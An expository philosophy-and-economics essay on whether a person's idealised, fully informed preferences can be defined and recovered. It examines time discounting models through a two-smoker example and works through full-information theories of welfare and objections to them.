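# Idealised Preferences: Whether a Person's Unbiased, Fully Informed Preferences Can Be Defined and Recovered, and How Time Discounting Bears on Them

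## What it means to correct a preference, and how discounting is measured

A smoker says they want to quit, then lights a cigarette. To judge what is good for the smoker, or what a government should do about cigarettes, we need to know whether the words or the act express what the smoker wants. Many philosophers and economists think that neither settles the matter, and that what is good for a person is what they would prefer with accurate beliefs, sound reasoning and no bias. An idealised preference is a preference corrected in some such way. A bias here is any influence that the correction should remove, and people disagree about which influences those are.

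Much of the disagreement concerns time. A cigarette gives pleasure at once and does most of its harm years later, and people tend to give a reward or a harm less weight the later it comes. Psychologists and economists call this delay discounting. If it is a bias, a smoker may want to quit once it is corrected, but if it is a taste, like a liking for coffee, there may be nothing to correct.

### Words, choices and corrected preferences

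The smoker's announcement is a stated preference. The lit cigarette is evidence of a revealed preference, a ranking of options that an observer infers from choices. Choices can also conflict with each other. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) mentions a smoker who is trying to quit and flushes her cigarettes down the toilet. An observer who saw only the flushing would infer the opposite ranking to an observer who saw only the lighting.

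Idealised preferences matter most to people who think that welfare, or how well a person's life goes, consists in getting what that person prefers. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, contrasts this preference-satisfaction theory with the rival views that welfare consists in mental states such as pleasure, and that it consists in having certain goods, such as health or friendship, whatever one feels or wants. A preference counts as satisfied when the thing preferred comes about, even if the person doesn't feel satisfied or never finds out.

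The theory comes in actual, informed and ideal versions. The actual version counts the preferences people have when they choose. The informed version counts those they can form from accurate information and careful judgement, within ordinary human limits. The ideal version is much more demanding. In 1982 the economist John Harsanyi described the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. In 2003 Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler described those people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. The informed and ideal versions also require some consistency, for instance that someone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C. Fumagalli reads the informed version as allowing gaps in both information and consistency.

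Suppose a smoker underestimates the risk of lung disease. If what is good for them depends on their actual preferences, the cigarette is good for them because they prefer it. If it depends on their informed preferences, we have to correct the belief first. Now suppose the smoker knows the risks and smokes anyway. More information would not change their preference. A correction could change it only by changing how they weigh later harm against present pleasure, and accurate beliefs and a consistent ranking may not be enough for that.

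Some people use preferences to assess welfare without believing that welfare consists in satisfying them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson give an evidential account, in which preferences are good evidence about welfare when people aim at their own benefit and judge it well. Correcting preferences matters on this account too, because the preferences of people who misjudge their own benefit are poor evidence about their welfare.

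Cost-benefit analysts have a more practical reason to distinguish idealised preferences from observed ones. They add up people's gains and losses from a policy, commonly valuing both by what people are willing to pay. If a smoker's purchases show what cigarettes are worth to them, a rule that cuts smoking imposes a loss that should be counted, but the same rule may benefit the smoker if their idealised preference is to abstain. Some economists try to remove the mistakes from observed choices, and they call the ranking that remains a purified preference.

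Fumagalli separates three questions about idealised preferences that arguments on the subject tend to confuse. The first is whether they are definable, meaning whether there is any fact about what this smoker would prefer under full correction. The second is whether anyone could discover those preferences, from behaviour or by any other means. The third concerns their authority, or why the actual smoker should care what a corrected version of themselves would choose. A positive answer to one question does not guarantee a positive answer to the others. There could be a definite fact about the smoker's corrected preferences that no observation would ever uncover. Or someone could work out exactly what the corrected smoker would choose and still face the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that a self with a radically different brain is somebody else and in no position to judge the actual person's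 welfare.

### The formulas

The standard way of writing discounting down goes back to a five-page article that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. A reward of size A that arrives after D periods has the present value

V = A × δ^D

where δ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, a reward of 100 is worth 90 one period away and 81 two periods away. This is exponential discounting: each period of delay removes the same proportion. The value of a whole plan is the sum of its discounted parts.

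Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that Samuelson proposed this formula to measure utility, not as a theory of how people ought to choose, and that he assumed a constant rate "for simplicity". He disavowed any link between utility in his sense and welfare, and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. Nevertheless, according to Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, economists adopted the formula almost at once, both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for public policy, including cost-benefit analysis.

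What is special about a constant rate came out in Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Strotz imagined a person who makes the best possible plan today, and asked whether they would still want to follow it later if nothing unexpected happened. When discounting depends on how far off a date is, the answer is yes only if the weight falls by the same proportion per unit of time. Someone deciding in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 must give those two years the same relative importance that they will give them in 1957. With any other curve the relative importance shifts as the dates come closer, and so does the best plan. (Discounting by calendar date is a different matter. If I care more about champagne on September 26 because it is my birthday, I can care exactly as much in March as in August.)

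Strotz suspected that most people are born with a curve that overvalues what is close. Evidence on its shape came from animals. Ainslie, a psychiatrist who did much of the early work, traces it to experiments in which birds pecked at two keys for grain and pecked less at a key the longer its grain took to arrive, in inverse proportion to the delay. The curve that fits best is a hyperbola, the form that Ainslie (1975), in *Specious Reward*, built into a theory of impulsiveness. In its simplest version it is

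V = A / (1 + kD)

where a larger k means steeper discounting. The proportion lost per unit of time is k/(1 + kD), so it shrinks as the delay grows. With k = 0.05 a day, value falls at 5 per cent a day at the start and at only 1.25 per cent a day sixty days out.

That shrinking rate can reverse a choice. With k = 0.05 a day, someone offered 50 now or 100 in 30 days values the 100 at 100/(1 + 1.5) = 40, so they take the 50. If both rewards are moved 60 days later, the 50 is worth 50/4 = 12.5 and the 100 is worth 100/5.5, about 18.2, so they prefer to wait for the 100, even though the amounts and the 30-day gap are unchanged. As time passes, they will keep preferring the 100 until the 50 is ten days away, when both are worth 33.3, and after that they will prefer the 50. An exponential discounter who also values 100 in 30 days at 40 never switches. With both rewards 60 days later, the 50 is worth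 8 and the 100 is worth 6.4, the same ratio as before, so they still prefer the 50.

This is dynamic inconsistency: preferring one option in advance and the other when the moment comes, with no new information.

Economists mostly use a simpler formula. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced it in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next, and Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to a single consumer at odds with their own later self. A reward available immediately keeps its full value. A reward that arrives D periods later has the value

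V = A × β × δ^D

so the weights run 1, βδ, βδ², and so on. The factor δ discounts steadily, as in Samuelson. The factor β, when it is below 1, takes an extra slice off everything that is not immediate, and economists call this present bias. Ericson and Laibson keep that name for this formula, but they call the wider class of models that give priority to the present "present-focused", on the ground that "bias" already implies a mistake.

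The hyperbola and the β-δ formula both allow reversals, but at different times. In the example above, the hyperbolic discounter switches ten days ahead, while a β-δ discounter switches only when the smaller reward is available immediately. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, think the β-δ formula is closer to the psychology, but they admit that few studies compare the two directly.

### Getting the numbers from choices

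To measure discounting, an experimenter offers a person many choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later to find the point where they are indifferent. Somebody who is indifferent between 50 now and 100 in 20 days has a hyperbolic discount rate, k, of 0.05 per day, since 100/(1 + 0.05 × 20) is 50. One such point cannot show the shape of the curve, because an exponential can also pass through it. The two curves differ at 60 days, when the 100 is worth 25 on the hyperbola and 12.5 on the exponential. Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2014), in *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, report that the hyperbola generally fits such choices better.

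The meaning of the fitted number is less clear. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, including doubt that it will arrive and the thought that one's tastes may change by then. They use "time preference" only for a preference for having the same utility sooner. An experiment that yields a k measures time discounting, but the dispute over whether the smoker is making a mistake is mostly about time preference.

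Most experiments on discounting offer cash, but the formulas apply to pleasures and pains at the time people feel them. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that a person who can borrow and save freely should take whichever payment is worth more at the going interest rate, however impatient they are. Many subjects don't do this, and nobody is sure how they choose instead.

A person's discount rate for money also does not carry over to health. Story and colleagues review one study of money, health and holidays in which the average correlation between a person's discount rates in different domains was only 0.25. In most of the studies they cover, between 3 and 10 per cent of people had negative discount rates for health, for example choosing to have an unavoidable illness sooner rather than later. I would not use a k from a cash experiment to measure how much a smoker cares about their lungs at sixty.

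### Two smokers

A stylised case avoids these measurement problems. A cigarette gives 10 units of pleasure now and causes 15 units of harm one period later, so without discounting the harm outweighs the pleasure. Two smokers face this choice. One is present-biased but has no steady discounting, with β = 0.6 and δ = 1. The other is steadily impatient, with β = 1 and δ = 0.6.

| | Cigarette in hand | One period ahead |
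|---|---|---|
| Present-biased smoker | 10 against 9: smokes | 6 against 9: plans to abstain |
| Steadily impatient smoker | 10 against 9: smokes | 6 against 5.4: plans to smoke |

With the cigarette in hand, both smokers discount the harm from 15 to 9 and smoke. One period earlier, the present-biased smoker multiplies both the pleasure and the harm by 0.6, because neither is immediate, so the harm outweighs the pleasure. The steadily impatient smoker multiplies the pleasure by 0.6 and the harm by 0.36, so the pleasure still outweighs the harm. Only the present-biased smoker therefore sincerely says they will quit and then doesn't.

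So steep discounting differs from inconsistent discounting. Steepness is how much value a reward loses per unit of delay, while inconsistency comes from that rate changing with the delay. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* (2007), for example, defines the two this way. Either can occur without the other. The steadily impatient smoker discounts steeply and never changes their mind. Someone with β = 0.9 and δ = 1 has inconsistent preferences but leaves this cigarette alone, since 10 is less than 13.5. Strotz concedes in a footnote that his inconsistent "spendthrift" may behave more cautiously than a consistent planner who discounts more.

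Whether the steadily impatient smoker is realistic depends on the length of a period. O'Donoghue and Rabin calculate that a steady discount of 1 per cent a day compounds to a yearly factor of 0.026, which would mean caring roughly 40 times as much about now as about a year from now, and nobody does. A steady factor of 0.6 a day is far more extreme and would cut next week's weight to under 3 per cent. If the period is a decade, however, 0.6 comes to a discount of about 5 per cent a year, which is ordinary, and a decade is a plausible delay for the harms of smoking. The present-biased smoker is realistic even with short periods, because β applies only once, whatever the period's length.

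The two smokers also respond differently to correction. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, favour judging people's welfare from a "long-run perspective", which amounts to setting β to 1. The present-biased smoker then weighs 10 against 15 and abstains. Nothing changes for the steadily impatient smoker, whose β is already 1. Making that smoker abstain requires raising δ above two-thirds, which means treating steady discounting itself as a mistake, a much more contested claim. Even setting β to 1 means favouring the earlier self's preferences over the later self's. Strotz doubted that anyone could justify that in general, since he thought of a person over time as a series of different individuals. But he was willing to trust people's plans for themselves if the plans started a couple of years off.

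### Knowing about one's own inconsistency

Economists call a present-biased smoker sophisticated if they correctly foresee their own future preferences, including the reversal, and naive if they expect their future self to have no present bias. A partly naive smoker knows they have a present bias but underestimates it, and even a small underestimate can lead them to mispredict what they will do. If their β is 0.6 but they believe it will be 0.7 tomorrow, they expect to weigh 10 against 10.5 and abstain. Tomorrow they will instead weigh 10 against 9 and smoke. Like the person in Strotz's example who resolves to quit after the weekend, they can go on making the same resolution for years.

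Foresight alone does not stop the sophisticated smoker, because the cigarette in hand is still worth 10 against 9. Foresight can even do harm. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, where a person must choose one moment to take an immediate reward, sophisticated people give in sooner than naive ones because they expect to give in later anyway and see less point in waiting.

Foresight does give a person a reason to act in advance. Strotz describes two ways of doing so. Consistent planning means choosing only among plans that one will carry out, and precommitment means removing an option or attaching a penalty to it. One period ahead, the present-biased smoker sees tomorrow's cigarette as a net loss of 3, so a sophisticated one would give up as much as 3 units of present pleasure to make it unavailable. A naive one would give up nothing, expecting to abstain without help. The steadily impatient smoker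 would also give up nothing, because they want the cigarette. Flushing the packet therefore shows an observer that the smoker prefers in advance not to smoke and doesn't expect to abstain unaided, which lighting up could not show. Keeping the packet doesn't show whether the smoker is naive or content to smoke.

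## The view that your good is what you would want with full information

The best-developed theory of idealised preferences holds that what is good for a person is what they would want if they were fully informed. It starts from the fact that people sometimes want things that won't benefit them and sometimes have no desire for things that would. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible, so the marriage would not benefit her. Sobel also imagines that he himself has never tasted pineapple and has no desire to, but would love it, so eating some would benefit him. The theory avoids both problems by asking what each of them would want if they knew what the marriage or the fruit was like.

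The theory is a form of subjectivism about welfare, the view that things are good for a person because of that person's own favourable attitudes to them. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's version of the idea behind subjectivism, that what is valuable for someone must connect with what they would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if they were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that we could benefit someone by giving her things in which she would never take any interest. A theory that lists good things, such as knowledge and friendship, has to allow that we could. A theory based on actual desires avoids this implication, but has trouble explaining what the bride got wrong. On the full-information theory, she is mistaken about her own good, but the standard is still her own because it is what she herself would want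 with full information.

The full-information view requires the information to be ordinary fact. If being fully informed included knowing which things are worth wanting, the view would rely on some other theory of the good. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, therefore exclude any condition of rationality that depends on a prior claim about what is objectively better for the person, such as the claim that a life spent counting blades of grass is worthless. The example comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). If someone would still want to count grass after vividly appreciating everything else he could do, a full-information theorist has to accept that counting grass is good for him.

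### From competent judges to plans of life

Sobel traces this view to John Stuart Mill, who judged the worth of pleasures by asking people who had experienced them. The basic idea is that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, then that option is better for them. Requiring full acquaintance corrects for inexperience. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, points out that Mill's test can be read in two ways. The informed choice could be what makes a pleasure higher, which is the reading a subjectivist needs, or experience could enable the judges to recognise that the pleasure was already higher.

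Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, begins with Hobbes's claim that whatever a man desires is what he calls good, and revises it. People often want what they know is bad for them on the whole, like champagne that is sure to disagree with them. Sidgwick thinks this is because they foresee the bad effects without "fore-feeling" them. The champagne may also disappoint. And prudent people suppress desires for things out of their reach, such as perfect health or great wealth, without thinking those things any less good. So Sidgwick defines the desirable as what a person would desire if they thought it attainable and had a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual, of what having it would be like. The strength of that desire measures how desirable the thing is.

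That definition covers a result taken by itself, but what is good on the whole also depends on the consequences. Sidgwick argues that never regretting a choice is not enough to make it good on the whole, because some conduct changes what people want, so that they come to prefer a lesser good and live until death as a "contented pig". A smoker who has no regrets at seventy may feel that way only because the habit has shaped their tastes. Sidgwick therefore identifies a person's future good on the whole with what they would desire now if they accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, all the consequences of every course open to them.

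Sidgwick called this an intelligible and admissible account of "good", and noted that it involves no judgment of value, only facts about what is or would be the case. But he thought it closer to common sense to give reason some authority. He preferred to define a person's good as what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason and they had only their own existence to consider. Philosophers who cite him as the founder of the full-information view usually cite the first definition rather than the one he preferred.

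Rawls applied the idea to whole lives. On his account, which he calls deliberative rationality, a person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection, knowing every relevant fact. They would imagine living out each plan and pick the one that best realises their more fundamental desires. Comparing whole plans addresses a problem that might remain if they only knew about each option separately, because a person can satisfy one well-informed desire after another and still end up with a life they would not have chosen. A smoker reasoning this way has to weigh the wish for a cigarette against, say, the wish to see their grandchildren grow up.

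### Changing a desire by exposing it to facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt used the psychology of conditioning to try to explain how knowledge could change a desire. On that theory, people learn to want things by association and can unlearn a desire in three ways, which Piper describes as pairing the thing with something unpleasant, no longer pairing it with the pleasure that first made it attractive, and reminding oneself how it differs from similar things one likes. Brandt's argument relies most on the third.

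Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, describes the procedure, which Brandt calls cognitive psychotherapy. It starts with an intrinsic desire, meaning one that would persist if the person put its likely consequences out of mind. The person then repeatedly brings the relevant available information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Nothing else may influence the outcome, which rules out a therapist's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced relaxation. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or be produced by it, and irrational if it cannot survive it. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Brandt holds that something belongs to a person's welfare only if they "would want it" when fully rational.

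Brandt expected four kinds of desire to fail. Piper illustrates them:

- Some rest on false beliefs. A person wants to become a stockbroker to satisfy their parents' wish for their financial security, then learns that the parents care more about whether they are happy.
- Others come from advertising or culture instead of experience, like a dislike of a low-prestige job that is quite satisfying in practice.
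- Some generalise from an untypical case, such as an aversion to all dogs after one bite.
- Severe early deprivation produces others, for example a drive to accumulate wealth after a poor childhood.

Piper doubts that all of these desires would disappear. Someone who reflects on their childhood poverty may congratulate themselves on how far they have come and want money even more.

Brandt can accept that, since any desire that survives is rational by his definition. He says so about desires learned so firmly in early life that nothing can extinguish them. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake, because it counts as rational the desires of a compulsive eater who is fully aware of the danger and of an alcoholic who has lost family, job and friends and still cannot control the drinking. To say that such people cannot really have appreciated the facts would be speculation, or would assume what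 Brandt needs to show. Sennett suggests a third category, of desires that are neither rational nor irrational because facts have no effect on them. That seems right for many cravings, but a theory of welfare would then need another way to decide whether to count them.

David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), drops the conditioning and keeps the vividness. His formula counts as values exactly those things that people would tend to value if conditions were ideal. The ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, and to value something is to desire to desire it. Someone who craves cigarettes and wishes they didn't therefore fails to value smoking, however strong the craving. In support, Lewis appeals to what people ordinarily do: as Sobel reports the argument, when we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it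 more fully, and we trust our desires more afterwards. (David Enoch has asked what entitles a subjectivist to correct desires at all, and Sobel answers that the point is an accurate view of what each option would be like.)

Harsanyi had the more practical aim of deciding whose preferences, and which of them, a utilitarian should satisfy. He held to "preference autonomy", the principle that the ultimate test of what is good for someone is their own wants. In an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982), he reconciled this principle with the fact that people's wants can be mistaken by separating manifest from true preferences. Manifest preferences are those a person shows in behaviour, including any that come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are the idealised ones described earlier, which the person would have if they knew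 the facts, reasoned carefully and were in the right state of mind. The last condition goes beyond information, since a person in a rage may know everything relevant.

Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those arising from sadism, envy or malice, from the total that society should maximise, even when they are someone's true preferences. His reason for this exclusion was different, which was to protect other people. It does not show that sadists are mistaken about their own good. Railton likewise allows that some people may have interests in things we find repulsive, and would rather call those things morally bad than deny that they could be good for anyone.

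### Why the informed self gives advice

Full information may change a person so much that what they would then want for themselves is no guide to what is good for them now. James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, says that giving him caviar today would do him no favour, even if he would want it had his palate been trained. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self's wish to tackle a hard theorem has little bearing on what is a good life for the labourer. A self who already knows everything would also have no desire for more information, which may be what the actual person needs.

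Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, therefore asks instead what an idealised version of a person, A+, would want the actual person, A, to want or pursue if A+ were to find himself in A's condition and circumstances. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, "complete and vivid knowledge" of A's body, psychology, history and circumstances, and no defects in reasoning about means to ends. Whatever satisfies the interests identified in this way is good for A. Philosophers call this the ideal-adviser model.

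Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which tourists often cannot detect by introspection. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows that clear fluids would soon help and would ease the homesickness too, and he knows how distasteful Lonnie would find them. He would want to want clear fluids instead of milk if he were in Lonnie's place, or at least to act as though he did.

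Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's constitution, tastes and surroundings make the fluids good for him, and that these facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would approve of them. Lonnie-Plus's approval does not make them good. Railton compares this to the chance that a sample of uranium will decay at a certain rate, which explains how confident an ideally informed person would be, not the other way round. So Lonnie can be wrong about his good without anyone else having an opinion on it. Such facts also explain why Tad, another dehydrated traveller, who wants clear fluids and drinks them, perks up while Lonnie stays listless.

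People can discover their interests by trial and error, without consulting an ideal self. In Railton's example, Lonnie drinks some lukewarm 7-Up because it is familiar, feels better the next day, and over several trips develops a taste for clear drinks when he is ill. Railton thinks this kind of learning ordinarily makes people better judges of their own interests than third parties are, but he warns that it becomes less reliable when a frustrated interest leads to bad results less directly. Cigarettes are a hard case because they give pleasure within seconds but do most of their harm years later.

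Railton gives a psychological reason for Lonnie to care what Lonnie-Plus thinks. People who wonder whether a desire is good for them usually suspect that they know too little or have not thought enough. If they became vividly convinced that they would not want themselves to have the desire after full reflection, they would presumably count that against acting on it, though the desire might remain. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton cannot keep this tie to motivation and also make a person's good independent of their present state of mind. In one example, David feels nothing about music, but full information would turn him into a fan. Advice to go to a concert won't motivate David if it rests on the fan's tastes, and if it rests on his present desires, his good is no longer independent of them. Railton can answer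 part of this, because the facts he counts in Lonnie's case include the ability to acquire new tastes as well as existing ones. If David would come to enjoy the concert, that is a fact about the actual David.

A more awkward problem concerns the adviser's motives. Heathwood points out that an ideal self might find the actual one's ignorance pathetic and wish it ill. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and that is what the theory was supposed to define. Shemmer tries a substitute, that the adviser may recommend only what the actual person could in principle reasonably accept, and concludes that the resulting theory no longer fits ordinary ideas of well-being. (Connie Rosati, Don Loeb, Velleman (1988) and Sobel in earlier work have a separate doubt, whether full information would lead a person to a single answer.)

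### The two smokers with full information

Both smokers in the earlier example smoke because they multiply the 15 units of later harm by 0.6, and the result, 9, is less than the cigarette's 10 units of pleasure. All of these definitions would correct a false belief about the harm. But if a smoker had thought the harm was 12, learning that it is 15 would raise its discounted weight only from 7.2 to 9. The harm would have to exceed 16.7 for the smoker to abstain. A competent judge of Mill's kind, who had experienced both the cigarette and the illness, could confirm that the illness is worse than the cigarette is good, but neither smoker disputes this.

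Vivid imagination might do more, because it might change the 0.6. If the smokers discount the harm because they foresee it without feeling in advance what it will be like, as Sidgwick's champagne drinker does, then imagining it adequately would increase its weight. Either smoker would abstain once that weight passed two-thirds. Sidgwick, Brandt and Lewis all require this sort of imagining, so by their definitions abstaining would be better for some people. But a person might picture an illness in full detail and still care less about it because it is thirty years away. The smokers would also have to imagine the pleasure of smoking vividly. Railton observes that adults get themselves to the dentist partly by keeping certain vivid thoughts about the immediate future at the edge of their attention, which a self with complete and vivid knowledge could not do.

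Piper gives the example of a 20-year-old who is tempted to start smoking and knows that at 60 they will be in great fear of dying from lung cancer, but finds 60 too far off to worry about. On Brandt's test, the desire to smoke is irrational if facts and logic extinguish it and rational if they don't, but the definition doesn't settle in advance which will happen. Brandt also holds that knowing about one's future desires is not enough to motivate action without a present desire to satisfy them. He argues that a desire one has now motivates more than an equally strong desire that one expects to have later. Piper replies that having a desire now means only that it motivates now, not that it is stronger than the later one. On Brandt's account, though, a smoker with little present concern for their later self could go through the whole procedure and still want to smoke.

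For the present-biased smoker, it also matters when we ask. Sidgwick's definition concerns what a person would desire "now", and a fully informed smoker who still has β = 0.6 will reverse their preference as before. By that definition, the same cigarette is bad for them when it is one period ahead and good for them once it is in hand. What Railton's adviser wants depends on whether he adopts the smoker's position in time. If he looks from outside and treats both the pleasure and the harm as lying ahead, he compares 6 with 9 and wants the smoker to abstain. But he is supposed to imagine himself in the smoker's actual circumstances, and if those include the smoker's position in time, he compares 10 with 9 and wants the smoker to have the cigarette. Timing makes no difference for the steadily impatient smoker, because an adviser who keeps that smoker's δ of 0.6 favours the cigarette from either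 position.

Requiring the person to be rational doesn't settle the matter unless we assume that impatience is irrational. Railton's version requires only good reasoning about means to ends, which the steadily impatient smoker can do. Harsanyi's state of mind "most conducive to rational choice" would exclude impatience if impatience is irrational, but that is the point in dispute. Sidgwick and Rawls thought that a rational person cares equally about all the times of their life, but Sidgwick treats this as a requirement of rational conduct separate from foresight and imagination. If we add it, both smokers weigh 10 against 15 and put the cigarette down.

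## The view that actual desires need no correction

Making both smokers care equally about every part of their lives changes more than what they know, but even correcting a false belief needs a defence. If things are good for a person because of that person's own attitudes, why should the attitudes of someone better informed count instead? Some subjectivists count people's actual desires, including the mistaken ones, and argue that this doesn't have the absurd consequences that led most subjectivists to require full information.

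### Enoch's dilemma

The challenge to idealisation that most helps defenders of actual desires comes from the philosopher David Enoch, a critic of subjectivism. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), he compares correcting desires with improving a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery or clean the mechanism to make my watch a better guide to the time, because the time doesn't depend on my watch. If the position of the hands determined the time, the watch could never be wrong and I would have no reason to improve it. Subjectivists think that desires make things good for us in roughly the way that this imaginary watch determines the time. When they correct desires, they seem to assume that something was already good and that the desires were a faulty instrument for detecting it.

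This leaves subjectivists with a dilemma. Actual desires have an obvious claim to count, because subjectivists aimed to tie a person's good to what that person cares about. But Enoch thinks that counting them gives hopelessly wrong answers, for instance that a doomed marriage is good for the bride who longs for it. Informed desires give better answers, but the natural reason to prefer them is that they are more reliable guides to an independent good.

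Enoch rejects two more reasons for appealing to informed desires. The first is that they give the right answers. He grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that people could construct many theories to fit the same cases, so a theory needs something else in its favour. The second is Lewis's point that people ordinarily check a desire by imagining its object more fully. Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that some things are worth wanting whatever anyone desires, and that doing it will help them find out which things these are. The practice would then support treating informed desires as evidence of what is good, not as what makes it good.

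Enoch concedes, however, that his argument does not count against a revisionary subjectivist, who could say that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer informed desires as a replacement that serves most of the same purposes. As Sobel points out, Brandt, Lewis and Railton all offered their theories in that spirit, so the dilemma does not apply to several of the most prominent theories it was meant to challenge.

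### Sobel's ice-cream test

Sobel also thinks Enoch overlooked the best reason for correcting desires, which is that correction helps us see what the options would be like. This is an independent fact, but an ordinary one and not a fact about value.

To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, we might have them cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. We could also run the test double-blind. These precautions help give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, and we can see why they help without knowing which flavour will win. Sobel thinks that full information likewise gives a person an accurate impression of their options in life. He adds that someone rigging a theory to produce answers they already believed would be unlikely to choose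 this one, since critics often complain that we can't know what a fully informed person would want.

Sobel connects this to what it is to want something. The bride wants the marriage as she imagines it. If she would stop wanting it once she learned what the marriage would really be like, then in one sense she never wanted that marriage. Informed desires are "more genuinely for their object", and Sobel thinks this gives a subjectivist reason to count them, whatever they are desires for.

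He also does not accept that actual desires are the natural starting point. Enoch argues that only actual desires connect a person's good to the person as they are. But visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse to ask on the ground that the desires the answer might produce are not yet one's own. People can also feel alienated from desires they do have, as a smoker may from a craving.

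Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, which presses the original challenge again: philosophers who build normative facts out of people's responses rarely let all of those responses count, and they have to justify favouring some. Against Sobel, I think the doubtful step is from accuracy to authority. A desire based on a false picture is still the person's own desire, and it takes a further argument to show that satisfying it does them no good. Ice cream makes that step look easy because what people want from ice cream is mostly a taste they enjoy. The taster may have wanted the most enjoyable flavour all along, in which case the test only tells them which one it is. Sobel considers this objection, which a referee raised, and answers that Enoch cannot use it, because Enoch demands a justification even for counting only what people want for its own sake. But others can use it.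 (Sobel concedes that subjectivism is more contentious outside matters of taste, though Sobel (2019), in *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons*, again starts from preferences for whiskies and pyjamas.)

So Sobel has shown that subjectivists can have a reason to inform desires without assuming an independent good, but not that they need to inform them. His reason also covers only information about what the options are like, and he says that a correction loses its support if it can't be relied on to provide this. A smoker who has a perfectly accurate impression of the illness, and still multiplies its weight by 0.6, fully meets his condition.

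### The marriage and the pineapple without correction

Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, argued that subjectivists had no good reason to start idealising. Murphy thinks a theory of actual desires can handle both kinds of case that persuaded them to do so: mistaken desires, like the bride's, and missing desires, like Sobel's for pineapple.

Many mistaken desires are for a means to something else. If the bride wants to marry her sweetheart because she expects a happy life with him, she wants the happy life for its own sake, and her mistake is thinking the marriage will provide it. Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel discusses, takes later disappointment as a sign that the person never wanted the thing for its own sake. If so, no desire needs correcting, because the desire that matters is the one for the end itself, and the person already had it.

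But she might want to marry him for its own sake. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, replies that getting what one wants can be good in itself and still bad overall. His theory counts only basic desires, meaning desires for something for its own sake. Satisfying one adds to a person's welfare in proportion to its strength, frustrating one subtracts in the same way, and the welfare in a life is the total. In his example, a thirsty man drinks from a river he doesn't know is polluted. The drink satisfies one strong desire, but the sickness frustrates many others, so his total is lower than if he had stayed thirsty. To show that the drink still did him some good, Heathwood compares the man's life with and without it only up to the moment before the sickness begins, and up to then the life with the drink is going better. Similarly, the wedding may be good in itself for the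 bride but bad for her overall because of the years that follow.

Heathwood also requires a person to go on wanting the thing while they have it. If the bride stops wanting the marriage soon after the wedding, having it no longer benefits her. Sidgwick thought such disappointments called for a perfect forecast. Heathwood thinks the timing requirement is enough, and he applies it to desires that come from advertising too. Someone who orders a gadget after a night of infomercials has often stopped wanting it by the time it arrives. But if they are pleased with it and can afford it, he sees no reason to deny that it benefits them, however they came to want it.

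The simple theory lets a person benefit from a satisfied desire without knowing that it is satisfied, which Heathwood sees as a more serious problem. He thinks the theory is probably false because of what he calls remote desires. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, I meet a stranger on a train, hope that he recovers from his illness, and never hear of him again. If he does recover, it is hard to believe that my life has gone better. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, considers whether a person has to be aware that a desire is satisfied in order to benefit. But requiring awareness would not correct the desires themselves, and informed desires can be remote too.

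Timing also matters in the pineapple case. Sobel doesn't want it now, but he would want it while eating it. Eden Lin's "Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize" (2019) generalises this into a theory called Same World Subjectivism. How good something would be for a person in a possible course of events depends on the attitudes they would have in that same course of events. To find out whether pineapple would benefit Sobel, we ask how he would feel about it while eating it, rather than what he would want if he had somehow learned the taste beforehand. This also avoids some of the problems that led Railton to introduce an adviser. If Griffin wouldn't enjoy caviar today, it would do him no good today, whatever he would want with a trained palate.

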